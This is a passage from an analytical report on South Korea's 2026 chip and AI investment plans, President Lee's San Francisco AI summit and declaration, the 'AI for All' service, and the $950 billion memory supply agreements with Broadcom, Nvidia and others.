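| 4,755, often shortened to 4,700 | Samsung Group (2,655) and the whole of SK Group (2,100) |

The $880 billion comes from Bloomberg's *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea’s AI lead* (Lee and Choi), which described it as a minimum. It is the easiest total to check because it contains only the two largest items.

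The president's office put the cost of transforming three provincial regions at 1,558 trillion won. The regional figures, from Asia Media Centre and *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑* (Lee, 2026), a briefing by Pusan National University's semiconductor institute, add up to exactly that total. It includes projects that have little to do with AI, but not GS's data centre in Donghae, which is outside the three regions. Chungcheong's 392 trillion won, for example, includes 2 trillion from the drug maker Celltrion and 67 trillion for Samsung's display factories. SK's investment in the southwest is 470 trillion won, 70 trillion more than the cost of its two fabs. The difference is close to the price of the 1 GW data centre SK plans there, which supports the estimate of 65 trillion to 67 trillion won per gigawatt.

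The 4,755 trillion won is the sum of Samsung's 2,655 trillion and SK's 2,100 trillion. SK's part consists of about 1,000 trillion for data centres and 1,100 trillion for memory (600 trillion in Yongin, 100 trillion in Cheongju and 400 trillion in the southwest). Samil PwC notes that both groups' figures include some existing investment, and that the company and government totals partly overlap. Adding 4,755 trillion to 1,461 trillion would count the southwestern fabs, the packaging plants and SK's first 5 GW of data centres twice.

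Samsung's figure appears in two versions because one covers Samsung Electronics and the other covers the whole Samsung Group. In its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), Samsung Electronics told investors that it expected to invest about 2,450 trillion won in Korea from the start of 2026 to the end of 2040. About 2,100 trillion of that is for semiconductors: 1,650 trillion at Yongin and existing complexes, 400 trillion in Gwangju, and apparently the 56 trillion for HBM packaging. The group figure is 2,655 trillion won. The extra 205 trillion would come from affiliates outside Samsung Electronics' accounts, such as the battery maker Samsung SDI and the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries.

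The group announced 2,030 trillion won for its chip clusters at Pyeongtaek and Yongin, 380 trillion more than the figure Samsung Electronics gave for Yongin and its existing chip sites. The group may have included other spending around Seoul, but it has not published a breakdown that would show whether it did.

SK's figure of 2,100 trillion won is hard to reconcile with its chairman Chey's statement at the same event that he expected SK to invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next ten years. At 100 trillion a year, SK would have spent about 1,000 trillion by 2036, but the data centres due by 2035 and the Yongin fabs due by 2033 would together cost 1,600 trillion. To finish both on time, SK would have to spend far more than 100 trillion a year or raise a lot of outside money.

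Currency conversion caused further confusion. Argus' *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) gives a dollar value for the 3,755 trillion won that is more than $400 billion below Converge Digest's $2.74 trillion. At the 29 June exchange rate, the sum was worth $2.43 trillion. The won was then near a 17-year low, and it gained more than 8% in July, according to the French Treasury's DG Trésor. The 1,350 trillion won was worth about $875 billion on the day of the announcement and $940 billion a month later, although the plan had not changed.

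Reuters at first reported investment of more than $576 billion, as in the South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026). That figure probably leaves out the data centres, since it is close to the 881 trillion won ($571 billion) for fabs and packaging.

Another total in circulation is €2.4 trillion. Jornal Económico's *Coreia do Sul anuncia plano de mais de um bilião de euros* (2026) converted 800 trillion won to €455 billion, or about 1,758 won to the euro. At that rate, €2.4 trillion is roughly 4,220 trillion won. The closest match is the sum of Samsung Electronics' 2,100 trillion won for semiconductors and SK Group's 2,100 trillion won, which is €2.39 trillion. The figure may instead be Converge Digest's $2.74 trillion converted to euros, which gives almost the same result. Either way, it includes company plans up to 2040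 and is well over twice the cost of the megaprojects. The full 4,755 trillion won would be €2.7 trillion.

### Whether to build now

The government's main argument was that Korea would lose its lead in memory if it waited. "Speed is the only way to survive," Lee said at the briefing. Kang said the industry now agreed that AI would keep pushing up demand for chips, and that Korean companies had to expand in advance or give up market share to rivals such as Micron. The government expects the world memory market to quadruple within five years, Yicai reported.

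The shortage of 2026 supports the case for expanding quickly, but it is weaker evidence for the southwestern fabs. SK Hynix has told investors that it expects demand to exceed supply for at least three years, according to Asia Media Centre. That forecast runs to about mid-2029, which is earlier than even the government's target date for the new fabs. The companies would be building them for a market that nobody can forecast with much confidence, in an industry where high prices have often led to overbuilding and then a slump. SK Hynix's decision to stage its spending according to demand limits this risk, but it also means that a fall in memory prices could delay or stop the fabs.

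Samsung's shares closed nearly 5% lower on the day of the announcement and SK Hynix's 1.7% lower, amid doubts about whether profits would last as chipmakers added capacity. Both shares had been falling since the previous Friday, so the plan was probably not the only cause.

### The dispute over the southwest

Lee also wanted growth outside the capital region. In a post on X the day before the briefing, he wrote that South Korea's development had produced "severe imbalances and discrimination" as well as great achievements. Industry has clustered around Seoul for decades, raising housing costs there while rural areas lost people, and the southwest has less industry than most of the country. Another reason to look further south was that Yongin and Pyeongtaek are running short of electricity and industrial water for further expansion, according to Yicai, although the southwest would also need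 new supplies of both.

The southwest is also the traditional stronghold of Lee's Democratic Party, and critics questioned the president's motives for favouring the regions, according to ntv's *Südkorea will mit "dreifacher Achse" KI-Dominanz sichern* (2026). A Gallup Korea poll had just put Lee's approval rating at the lowest level of his presidency. Kang denied that the government had pressured the companies and attributed the investment to the change in demand for chips. An unnamed business source told Financial News that government pressure alone could not decide investments on which a company's survival depended.

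These denials are weak evidence because Samsung and SK need the government's help with land, power and permits, so their executives would have little reason to complain in public. A company can also expand for commercial reasons but choose the location for political ones. Chungcheong and the southeast also received investments, but the southwest, the base of Lee's party, received by far the largest share.

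The companies' own statements are better evidence of their commitment than the government's announcement. The government announced four fabs in the southwest, but Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, said the company was reviewing Gwangju as a "candidate site". According to Reuters, Samsung was considering the city because it expected government support with electricity, water, workforce development and living conditions. SK spoke of a location "that meets requirements", and Chey did not name one. Korean media noticed the difference between the government's language and the companies'.

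Samsung's disclosure to investors was somewhat firmer, since it included the 400 trillion won for Gwangju and the development of a chip cluster there. But Samsung left the board resolution date blank and described the whole plan as a guideline that could change with market conditions. SK Hynix's spending still needed board approval, which was to come in stages. So neither company had made a binding commitment to build in the southwest as of 29 June.

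Staffing may prove as difficult as financing. Koreans speak of a "southern limit line" beyond which chip companies struggle to set up because skilled people prefer to stay near the capital. Kang declared after the briefing that the line had collapsed, according to Bizhankook's *Government Provides Infrastructure, Samsung and SK Provide Investment*. This claim was premature because nobody had yet moved. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, asked at the same event for better schools and living conditions around regional industrial complexes.

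Lee replied that creating a city where people would gather and live mattered more than building a factory. The government promised new "enterprise-type" cities with housing and schools close to the plants, and fast transport that would put major hubs within an hour's travel. It also set a target of training 100,000 semiconductor workers, partly through regional universities. It may be easier to keep graduates who already live in the southwest than to move engineers whose families live near Seoul. But new fabs need experienced engineers from the start, and the first ones would have to come from the existing plants.

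Kang-Kook Lee, an economist at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, raised a different objection. He told Nikkei Asia that Samsung and SK Hynix had probably been planning to increase capacity anyway, because their future success depended on it. The Yongin and Pyeongtaek projects support this view, as both were under way before the briefing. The government can still claim some credit if its help with infrastructure and permits allows the companies to finish those projects years earlier. The government probably had the most influence on the choice of the southwest for the next four fabs, which is also the part of the plan that Samsung and SK Hynix could most easily drop.

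## The San Francisco summit and President Lee's declaration

President Lee went to San Francisco to find foreign partners and money for the three megaprojects. At a briefing in Seoul on 22 July 2026, his policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said the summit would connect the investment announced in June with foreign technology and capital. Lee also hoped to secure concrete results, including investment, from the companies he met. *李, 美서 샘 올트먼·젠슨 황 만난다* (문, 2026) reports that a senior official told reporters to expect long-term contracts and some "quite meaningful" numbers. The companies had therefore probably agreed on most of the deals before Lee left Seoul.

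### The meetings and the summit on 24 July

Lee began by meeting four American chief executives, one after another, at a San Francisco hotel. *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S* (Choi, 2026) gives the order as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Hock Tan of Broadcom. Lee asked all four to do more in Korea.

Amodei said Anthropic worked closely with Korean memory companies, which had "invested heavily" in it, so some of its suppliers may also be shareholders. He also wanted to cooperate on data centres and said quick government approvals would be crucial for them. Choi quotes him as saying that Anthropic had already signed memorandums with Korea's science ministry and would test AI security under them, but The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026) reports that the two sides had yet to sign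 one.

Lee asked Altman for help with the megaprojects and for his views on how to distribute wealth in the AI era. According to Lee's spokesperson, Altman replied that giving the public a share in companies' gains might work better than simple cash support. Lee told Huang that deliveries of the GPUs Nvidia had promised in 2025 were going smoothly. Huang announced a joint AI research laboratory with KAIST, a Korean science and technology university. Tan told Lee that competing in AI depended on long-term investment in memory, data centres and talent.

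Later that day the science ministry held the San Francisco AI Summit at The Midway, an events venue. Kim's office had expected about 150 guests, but more than 230 came, including researchers, startup founders, investors and students, according to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026). The four Americans sat on stage with the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver while Lee read his declaration from the podium.

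Soh Kim of Stanford University then moderated a discussion among the eight executives. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, took part by video. Huang said Nvidia could not have invented its AI supercomputers without HBM, and Altman said the AI revolution would not have happened without Korea, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. Memory was scarce at the time, so both men had good reason to praise their suppliers.

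Korean and American companies signed six agreements around the summit, as 서 (2026) reports in *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*:

- Samsung Electronics with Broadcom, on memory and foundry work
- SK Hynix and SK Telecom with Nvidia, on memory and data centres
- SK Hynix with Microsoft, on memory
- SK Telecom with Anthropic, on a data centre
- Samsung SDS with Anthropic, on new markets and training engineers
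- Naver with Nvidia, on AI factories (large data centres for training and running AI)

The chip agreements make up the $950 billion. The ministry's list does not include the memory supply deals that Amodei said Anthropic had signed with Samsung and SK Hynix. OpenAI is not on the list, although Altman was on stage and Lee had asked him for more investment that day. OpenAI's data centre plans in Korea were already running late.

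In his closing remarks, Lee compared AI to a "new fire" that humanity had discovered. He said people could not avoid it and had to respond, which Korea had shown it was good at doing. According to *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"* (송대성, 2026), Lee also argued that economies need the fairness and predictability that democracy provides. He cited the turmoil of about two years earlier, when his predecessor Yoon declared martial law and failed, as proof of Korea's democratic strength. The fire comparison does not appear in the official text of the declaration. Lee had used it before, telling ministry officials on 16 July that AI was almost as significant as fire and electricity, according to The Asia Business Daily.

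Lee then had dinner with Huang, Tan, the Korean chairmen and Rani Borkar, who runs Microsoft's data centre hardware business, at The Ramp, a waterfront restaurant. They ate fish and chips and small burgers, according to Kim (2026), in *“Another bottle of beer?” Jensen Huang’s joke*. Lee taught the guests a toast built on *sikgu*, a Korean word for family that refers to people who eat together. The American executives told Lee that Korea needed its own AI model and could build a leading one quickly with enough investment, according to The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. Training such a model takes thousands of accelerators, which Nvidia sells.

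### Venture capital and Korean residents on 25 July

The next day Lee met six venture capital firms: Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst and New Enterprise Associates. Together they manage about $300 billion, according to *Government Strengthens Investment Cooperation With Silicon Valley VCs* (Jung, 2026). Each firm signed a memorandum of understanding with the National Pension Service, which invests Koreans' public pension contributions.

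The presidential office had presented the memorandums as a way to bring foreign money to Korean startups. The firms praised Korean engineers and said they wanted to invest more, but announced no amounts. The pension fund will draw up a plan for investing in overseas venture capital firms, according to Wowtale's *Silicon Valley's Top VCs Gather with President Lee* (2026). This was the only specific next step, so Korean pension savings may reach Silicon Valley before any additional American money reaches Korean startups. The fund could still benefit if the firms give it access to good investments it would not otherwise find.

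Some of the firms were already active in Korea, including Andreessen Horowitz, which said it had invested in more than 20 Korean companies and had just set up an office there. Vinod Khosla said Korea would benefit from a culture that tolerates failure, and Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst said startups needed a larger pool of venture capital to grow. In *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung* (2026), Lee promised to reform visa rules that keep foreign entrepreneurs out and to coordinate state funds, pension funds and private capital, but he did not give a date for either.

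Lee also had lunch with Korean residents of San Francisco. He repeated the comparison with fire and told them that AI offered "a truly new opportunity for Korea", according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). He said that Korea had so far learned from other countries and followed them, and that he now wanted it to stay half a step ahead.

*President Lee Holds Meeting with Korean Residents in the U.S.* (Choi, 2026) reports that Lee also said world industry would stop without Korea's "two semiconductor plants". He presumably meant the companies Samsung and SK Hynix, since each runs several plants. The claim was fair for AI accelerators in 2026, because Micron could not have replaced the two companies' HBM quickly, but it depends on their keeping a lead that competitors are trying to close.

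### What the declaration commits Korea to

The *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026) is a speech by one president, and no other state or executive on stage signed it. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024, by contrast, came from the leaders of ten countries and the European Union (外務省, *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言*, 2024, the Japanese foreign ministry's translation).

Early in the speech, Lee referred to "about 4,700 trillion won in an AI megaproject". That sum covers all of Samsung's and SK's domestic investment plans, not only the megaprojects. Lee also said the companies behind the new investment initiative were together worth over 20 quadrillion won, about $14 trillion at 1,447 won to the dollar.

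Lee then made four commitments.

Lee pledged a dependable supply of chips, saying Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain" and help companies build AI infrastructure "under any circumstances". The concrete part of this pledge is the June investment plan, which would spread chip production between the Seoul region and the provinces. Lee called this network a national safeguard that would keep production going through any crisis and prevent future shortages.

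The government cannot guarantee a dependable supply of chips. Samsung and SK Hynix own the plants and decide when to build them, and neither had made a binding commitment to the four southwestern fabs. Having plants in several regions would help if a flood or power failure hit one of them, but less in a war or blockade that affected the whole country. Lee did not offer foreign customers a reserve stock, a guaranteed share of output or a limit on prices, so they still have to secure their supply through contracts with the manufacturers.

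Lee promised that Korea would adopt AI faster than any other country, in factories, public services and daily life, and become a "global AI test bed". The data from this use would improve AI systems, which would make industry more productive. The speech gives no measure of speed, so there is no way to tell whether Korea has kept the promise. The one dated project in the speech, "AI for All", was to start towards the end of 2026 and involve all 50 million citizens.

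Lee presented "AI for All" to the American executives as a new source of demand for the world's AI industry. But the project's rules require operators to use Korean models for at least half of the service, and allow foreign ones only for functions that Korean models handle poorly, such as difficult reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore gain little from it directly, while Nvidia supplies the GPUs.

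**Partnerships that widen the world market.** Korea would help other countries develop AI tools suited to their languages, cultures and industries. Lee described this as an investment in a shared market that should do more than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. He named one project, the Global AI Hub, which the government is developing with international organisations. In the speech, he did not say which organisations, where the hub would be, what it would cost or when it would open. The hub's slogan also contains the words "AI for All", but the hub is separate from the domestic service.

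Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argue that Korea is well placed to link richer and poorer countries because it went from receiving aid to giving it. They note that most of Korea's work with developing countries has focused on India and Southeast Asia. Korea sells memory chips worldwide, so it also has a commercial interest in more countries using AI. That interest makes this commitment more credible than its lack of detail suggests.

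**Human-centred AI with shared benefits.** The concrete item here is the Framework Act on AI, Korea's general AI law. The official English text of the speech says that Korea "enacted" it "last January", while the Korean version correctly says that it took effect in January 2026. Parliament had passed it earlier. Chanlett-Avery and Lee date the enactment to January 2025 and call the act the world's second such law, after the European Union's.

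Lee directly mentioned safety only once in his speech, when he said he hoped to share Korea's efforts to put "safe, trustworthy AI systems" into use. He did not discuss testing powerful models before release, criminal misuse or the risk of losing control of AI systems. The Seoul Declaration, adopted at a summit Korea hosted jointly with Britain, had treated safety as one of three connected goals, supported national AI safety institutes and recognised that the developers of the most advanced models have special responsibilities. The difference is probably because Lee was looking for investors in San Francisco. The AI security work planned by Anthropic and the science ministry was more specific than anything Lee said about safety.

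### The "AI Universal Basic Society"

Lee used this name for a society that more firmly guarantees everyone's fundamental rights, "from education to healthcare", and leaves nobody behind, including small businesses and vulnerable people. He did not promise any payment in the speech, although the English name resembles "universal basic income", a regular cash payment to everyone. The Korean term, *AI gibon sahoe*, has no word for "universal", and The Korea Herald translates it as "AI Basic Society".

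Lee had already raised the idea at the APEC summit in November 2025, when he promised a "Global AI Basic Society" in which all of humanity would benefit equally from technological progress, according to Financial News. It is also one of the 12 areas in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's AI action plan.

In the weeks before the summit, officials described it mainly as a matter of access to AI. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said on 13 July that building infrastructure was not enough to make a country an AI power, and that every citizen would have an AI agent (정, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 프로젝트 본격화*). Eight days later, Kim Yong-beom called AI a basic right, not a luxury (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*).

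Sharing the profits from AI fairly is much harder than providing free access to a chatbot. On profits, Lee said only that Korea was "actively deliberating on a new model of distribution" and that no country had a complete answer. He did not say whether the money would come from taxes, public shareholdings or voluntary company contributions, whether foreign AI companies would contribute, or whether people would receive cash, shares or better services. He was unlikely to announce a plan to an audience of executives whose companies might have to pay for it. Distribution matters more in Korea than in most countries because two chipmakers receive a large part of the country's gains from AI.

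### The call for a blueprint

The Korea Times editorial *Korea's ambitious AI vision* supported the declaration but asked for a detailed blueprint, and reported calls for specific figures to clarify the MOUs. It warned that demand for chips rises and falls, and that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had just raised money on the stock market to catch up. It urged the government to speed up work on electricity, water and transmission lines, and to exempt advanced technology researchers from the 52-hour workweek limit.

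Government statements from those days do not give the detail. Bae said the ministry would carry out the declaration quickly and support the companies' deals, but gave no steps or dates. On 27 July Ha Joon-kyung, the president's senior secretary for economic growth, responded to a different complaint, that the government was taking credit for the companies' own deals. 최 (2026) reports in *靑 “美 샌프란시스코 AI 협력, 정부 없이는 불가능”* that Ha agreed the companies had led, but said the projects were too large for them to manage alone and that the government had brought them together and laid the national groundwork.

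That argument is reasonable for the data centres, which need land, power and permits. It is weaker for the memory agreements, because Nvidia and Microsoft were short of memory and would have wanted long-term supplies even without a summit.

### Whether "AI for All" has started

"AI for All" had not opened to the public by 5 December 2026. The science ministry plans to launch it on 15 December, and the three operators were completing their final reviews, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). A launch on that date would keep Lee's promise to start towards the end of the year.

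The government set out the terms on 21 July, three days before the speech. Each operator must offer a general chatbot and an agent for public services. The agent is meant to find benefits a person qualifies for, check the conditions and submit the application. The essential functions must be free and unlimited, but operators can sell advertising or charge for specialised features. They are also responsible for protecting users' data, according to *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026).

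On 28 August the ministry chose groups led by two large telecoms companies, SK Telecom and KT, and by Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app. Users would be able to make reservations and payments through messages and phone calls, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026).

The test phase was more limited than planned. Officials first wanted it to begin in September and allowed operators to open it to everyone. By early September they expected it in October, and on 1 December only people connected with the services were using the test version. 송 (2026) reports in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* that Bae told the Cabinet that day the full version might not be ready until the end of 2027. The December launch will therefore be a first version, with links to public services added in stages.

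Bae also said, without citing a benchmark, that the service had reached 90% of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions. An official had said in July that the number of users would be a better test than benchmark scores, and that the government might replace operators that attracted very few users. The number of users is a sensible test because Koreans can already use ChatGPT and other foreign services for free, within limits.

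The main doubt about the service is its cost. An operator's computing bill rises with every question, so a popular free service without usage limits could become very expensive. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, raised this problem a week before the summit. The state is lending the operators up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or one for nearly 100,000 citizens. Officials think this is enough to develop the service, and plan to help with running costs from 2027. If most of the population used the service regularly, the operators would need far more computing power.

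At the Cabinet meeting on 1 December, Lee suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service, because their use would improve it. The government is considering the dividend and vouchers as ways to attract users, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). The dividend is the closest Lee has come to proposing a specific way to share the gains from AI. But it would pay the most to the heaviest users, and the vulnerable people Lee promised not to leave behind are likely to be among those who use the service least.

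## What makes up the $950 billion

The $950 billion is the sum of two figures that Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, gave reporters the day after the summit: $200 billion for Samsung's work with Broadcom and $750 billion for SK Group's work with Nvidia and other technology companies. Kim presented both as chip business over five years. The companies had signed an MOU and letters of intent, which are usually not binding. SK and Nvidia also describe the largest agreement differently from Kim.

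| Parties | What the agreement covers | Period | Document | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics and Broadcom | HBM and other memory, foundry work, packaging | Through 2030 | MOU | More than $200 billion |
| SK Hynix, SK Telecom and Nvidia | HBM and other memory, and a data centre of up to 2 GW | None stated in the joint release | Letters of intent | More than $500 billion |
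| SK Hynix and Microsoft | Server memory | Medium to long term | Not named | Part of the remaining $250 billion |
| SK Group with Anthropic and others | Data centres, possibly memory | Not stated | MOU for Anthropic's data centre | Part of the remaining $250 billion |

### Samsung and Broadcom

Samsung (2026) announced that the two companies "expect the collaboration to be estimated at more than $200 billion" over five years through 2030. A Reuters story, carried by DealStreetAsia as *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*, reported "up to $200 billion", which makes the figure a maximum instead of a minimum. The period is five years only if all of 2026 is counted. Measured from the signing, it is about four and a half years, which raises the average from $40 billion to $44 billion a year.

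Samsung would supply HBM for Broadcom's next AI accelerators, but it is less clear what its foundry would make. Kim Yong-beom told reporters that the foundry would produce AI chips, and Nam also linked the foundry work to Broadcom's accelerators. In its announcement, Samsung said it would use its 2-nanometre and more advanced processes for Broadcom products "including" wireless communications chips, and expected to add packaging for AI and networking chips. It did not name any accelerator that it would manufacture. Samsung might therefore supply the memory for Broadcom's AI processors while another foundry makes the processors.

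The companies did not break down the $200 billion into memory and foundry work. Foundries usually agree on a price for each design, while memory prices follow the market, so the $200 billion is more exposed to a fall in memory prices if most of it is HBM.

Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung had "won a contract", but Samsung has not published terms for the Broadcom figure comparable to those for the contract it signed with Tesla in July 2025. Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), a disclosure to investors, gave the Tesla contract's exact value (about 22.8 trillion won) and its end date of 31 December 2033, and stated that Tesla would pay nothing in advance. The Broadcom figure, about 290 trillion won, is nearly 13 times as large and covers a shorter period.

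### SK Group and Nvidia

SK and Nvidia signed letters of intent for a partnership worth more than $500 billion, according to their joint release (NVIDIA, 2026). SK Hynix would give Nvidia a stable supply of memory, and the two would develop future generations of memory together. SK Telecom would build a data centre with Nvidia's equipment. The companies gave no quantities, prices or end date. SK Hynix added a notice that readers should not rely on the release for "any contract, commitment, or investment decision". Such notices are routine, and the letters may contain firmer terms, but outsiders cannot assume that they do.

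Both parts of the partnership were public before the summit. SK Telecom had announced its data centre plan in June, and Tom's Hardware traces the memory agreement to the same month. The companies called the July memory agreement a follow-up to their earlier technical partnership. The summit added the letters of intent and the $500 billion value.

In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) believe that Nvidia has probably secured favourable HBM prices and large volume commitments for 2027. They also expect a long-term agreement for SOCAMM, a compact module of low-power server memory. They caution that the final terms could differ from their estimate. If they are right, the firmest HBM volumes cover the first year and a half of the five years, and SK Hynix has accepted lower prices in return.

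### Microsoft and the other buyers

SK Hynix and Microsoft did not announce a value for their agreement. Soyeon Kim (2026), in *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA*, reports that the two had signed a supply agreement for server memory. Nam reports only that they had "agreed to explore ways" to provide it. The companies also plan to design memory for AI workloads, test it in working servers and turn the results into new standards for server memory.

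Microsoft already buys DRAM and flash memory from SK Hynix, according to Moon. Before the summit, Dataconomy reported that the two were finalising a contract worth "tens of trillions" of won for DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM. They were discussing a minimum price and advance payments. Even at 90 trillion won, or $62 billion at the government's summit rate, this contract would be only a quarter of the $250 billion left after Nvidia's share.

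SK has not said who would buy the rest. Google is a plausible buyer. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet Aju News, reported that SK Hynix was seeking a five-year agreement with Google for ordinary DRAM, with two more years if Google also received next-generation HBM. Anthropic is another plausible buyer, given the supply deal that Amodei mentioned at the summit. Chey told the same audience that OpenAI had asked SK to supply it with chips directly.

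Money Today reported that by the end of July, SK Hynix had finished negotiating long-term agreements with more than ten customers, reportedly including Nvidia and Microsoft. Some of the $750 billion is therefore probably covered by firmer terms than those in the summit documents, though SK Hynix has not said how much.

### "This is not an investment"

At the briefing, Kim Yong-beom called the chip agreements "advance orders". The Korea Herald quotes him as saying, "This is not an investment." Kim said the American customers were promising to buy larger volumes of memory if the Korean companies produced them.

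An investor puts money into a company or project and expects a return, while a customer pays for goods. If Nvidia buys $10 billion of HBM, SK Hynix records $10 billion of revenue, and Nvidia gets chips but no share in SK Hynix or its factories. SK Hynix still has to pay for new plants, although it can use its profits, and having a long-term customer makes it easier to borrow.

Kim was right that the chip agreements are not investments, but "orders" is too strong a word for an MOU or a letter of intent. *S Korean chipmakers to supply US tech firms in $950 bln deals*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, says the companies had agreed to "pursue cooperation", a more cautious phrase from the same briefing.

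Officials had encouraged the confusion. Before the summit, Kim said the deals would include long-term supply contracts and "strategic investment partnerships", according to Quartz (2026). At the briefing where he denied that the chip deals were an investment, he also spoke of "concrete investment and cooperation plans" across all three megaprojects. That description fits the data centres, which American companies may help fund, but it was easy to apply to the $950 billion too. *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026) described the Samsung and SK agreements as "massive investment plans".

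American investors worried instead that Nvidia had taken on a huge bill. Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the Monday after the summit, following news of the SK partnership and a report that Nvidia might help finance a data centre campus for OpenAI, according to The Information's *Why Investors Shouldn’t Panic About Nvidia’s Commitments* (2026).

### Whether the $750 billion is all memory

Kim Yong-beom counted the whole $750 billion as memory that SK would supply. If that is correct, more than $500 billion would go to Nvidia and up to $250 billion to other customers. In *South Korea secures nearly $1tr in AI partnerships*, Yoo (2026) also reads the Nvidia agreement as more than $500 billion in planned HBM supplies.

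SK and Nvidia say that their $500 billion covers data centres as well as memory. SK also described its $750 billion total as a partnership in AI infrastructure, including chips and data centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership*.

In a Facebook post that Kim Hyun-ah reported for Edaily, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, described the $750 billion as a chip supply and data centre partnership with Nvidia alone. That cannot be right, because Nvidia's own figure is about $500 billion and SK also named Microsoft and Anthropic. But Bae, whose ministry organised the summit, agreed with the companies that the total included data centres.

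The companies' release is more reliable than Kim's summary because they negotiated the agreement and approved the release's wording. The $500 billion is probably the sum of SK Hynix's sales to Nvidia and SK Telecom's spending on a data centre, much of it on Nvidia's equipment.

The data centre's size gives a rough idea of how much to subtract. Kan and colleagues put the cost of Korea's planned 18.4 GW at $919 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, while the June plan works out to about $42 billion per gigawatt. At those rates, SK Telecom's 2 GW would cost between $84 billion and $100 billion. The table uses $50 billion per gigawatt and treats the Nvidia agreement as exactly $500 billion.

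| If the total includes | Memory for Nvidia | Memory for other buyers | All SK memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, as Kim Yong-beom described it | $500 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| SK Telecom's 2 GW with Nvidia | $400 billion | $250 billion | $650 billion |
| The same, plus 1 GW for Anthropic | $400 billion | $200 billion | $600 billion |
| 5 GW with Nvidia | $250 billion | $250 billion | $500 billion |

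The 5 GW case is included because Tom's Hardware lists future AI infrastructure expansions as part of the Nvidia partnership. SK plans 5 GW in the first phase of its data centre programme, but part of that is for AWS, so this is close to the lowest figure that the published descriptions could support. A total of $600 billion to $650 billion seems more likely. The other buyers would then receive a combined $40 billion to $50 billion of memory a year.

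The $500 billion may count some HBM twice, once when SK Hynix sells it to Nvidia and again when SK Telecom buys the accelerators that contain it. Any double counting would be small. At eight stacks and 2,500 watts per GPU, the figures used earlier, 2 GW needs 6.4 million stacks. Even at an assumed $1,000 each, they would cost $6.4 billion, a little over 1% of the $500 billion.

Adding the summit's data centre plans to the $950 billion causes a larger error, because it would count one site twice. *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026), by the research firm TrendForce, treats the 5 GW of data centres announced at the summit as separate from the chip package, but also reports that the SK–Nvidia agreement inside the package covers a data centre of up to 2 GW.

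### How the figures compare with actual chip sales

Spread evenly over five years, SK's $750 billion is $150 billion a year and Samsung's $200 billion is $40 billion a year. SK Hynix's revenue in 2025 was about 97 trillion won, or $67 billion at the summit exchange rate. SK's annual average is more than twice that, and the full $750 billion is about 11 years of SK Hynix's sales at the 2025 level. Samsung's chip division had revenue of roughly 130 trillion won ($90 billion) in 2025, so the Broadcom agreement would average a little under half of that each year.

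The figures look much less extraordinary when compared with 2026 sales. DRAM makers together sold nearly $155 billion worth in the second quarter, or about $620 billion at an annual rate. If SK Hynix had 29% of those sales, roughly its share in the third quarter, it was selling $180 billion of DRAM a year at the time of the summit, more than the $150 billion. By the same estimate, Samsung's DRAM sales were more than $230 billion a year, about six times the Broadcom average, which also includes foundry work.

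Most of the difference between 2025 and 2026 comes from price. Contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, while SK Hynix expected the volume of DRAM demand to grow about 25% over the year, according to Money Today. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose 30% in the second quarter, TrendForce reported.

The next table shows SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in five years under different assumptions, starting from $180 billion a year. If output grew 25% a year, it would be about 2.4 times as high in the fifth year as in the first. This is ambitious but not absurd, since the government aims to double memory capacity around Seoul within five years and finer manufacturing processes also increase output.

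| Average price over five years | No growth in volume | Volume grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in mid-2026 | $900 billion | $1,480 billion |
| Half the mid-2026 price | $450 billion | $740 billion |
| One-third of the mid-2026 price | $300 billion | $490 billion |

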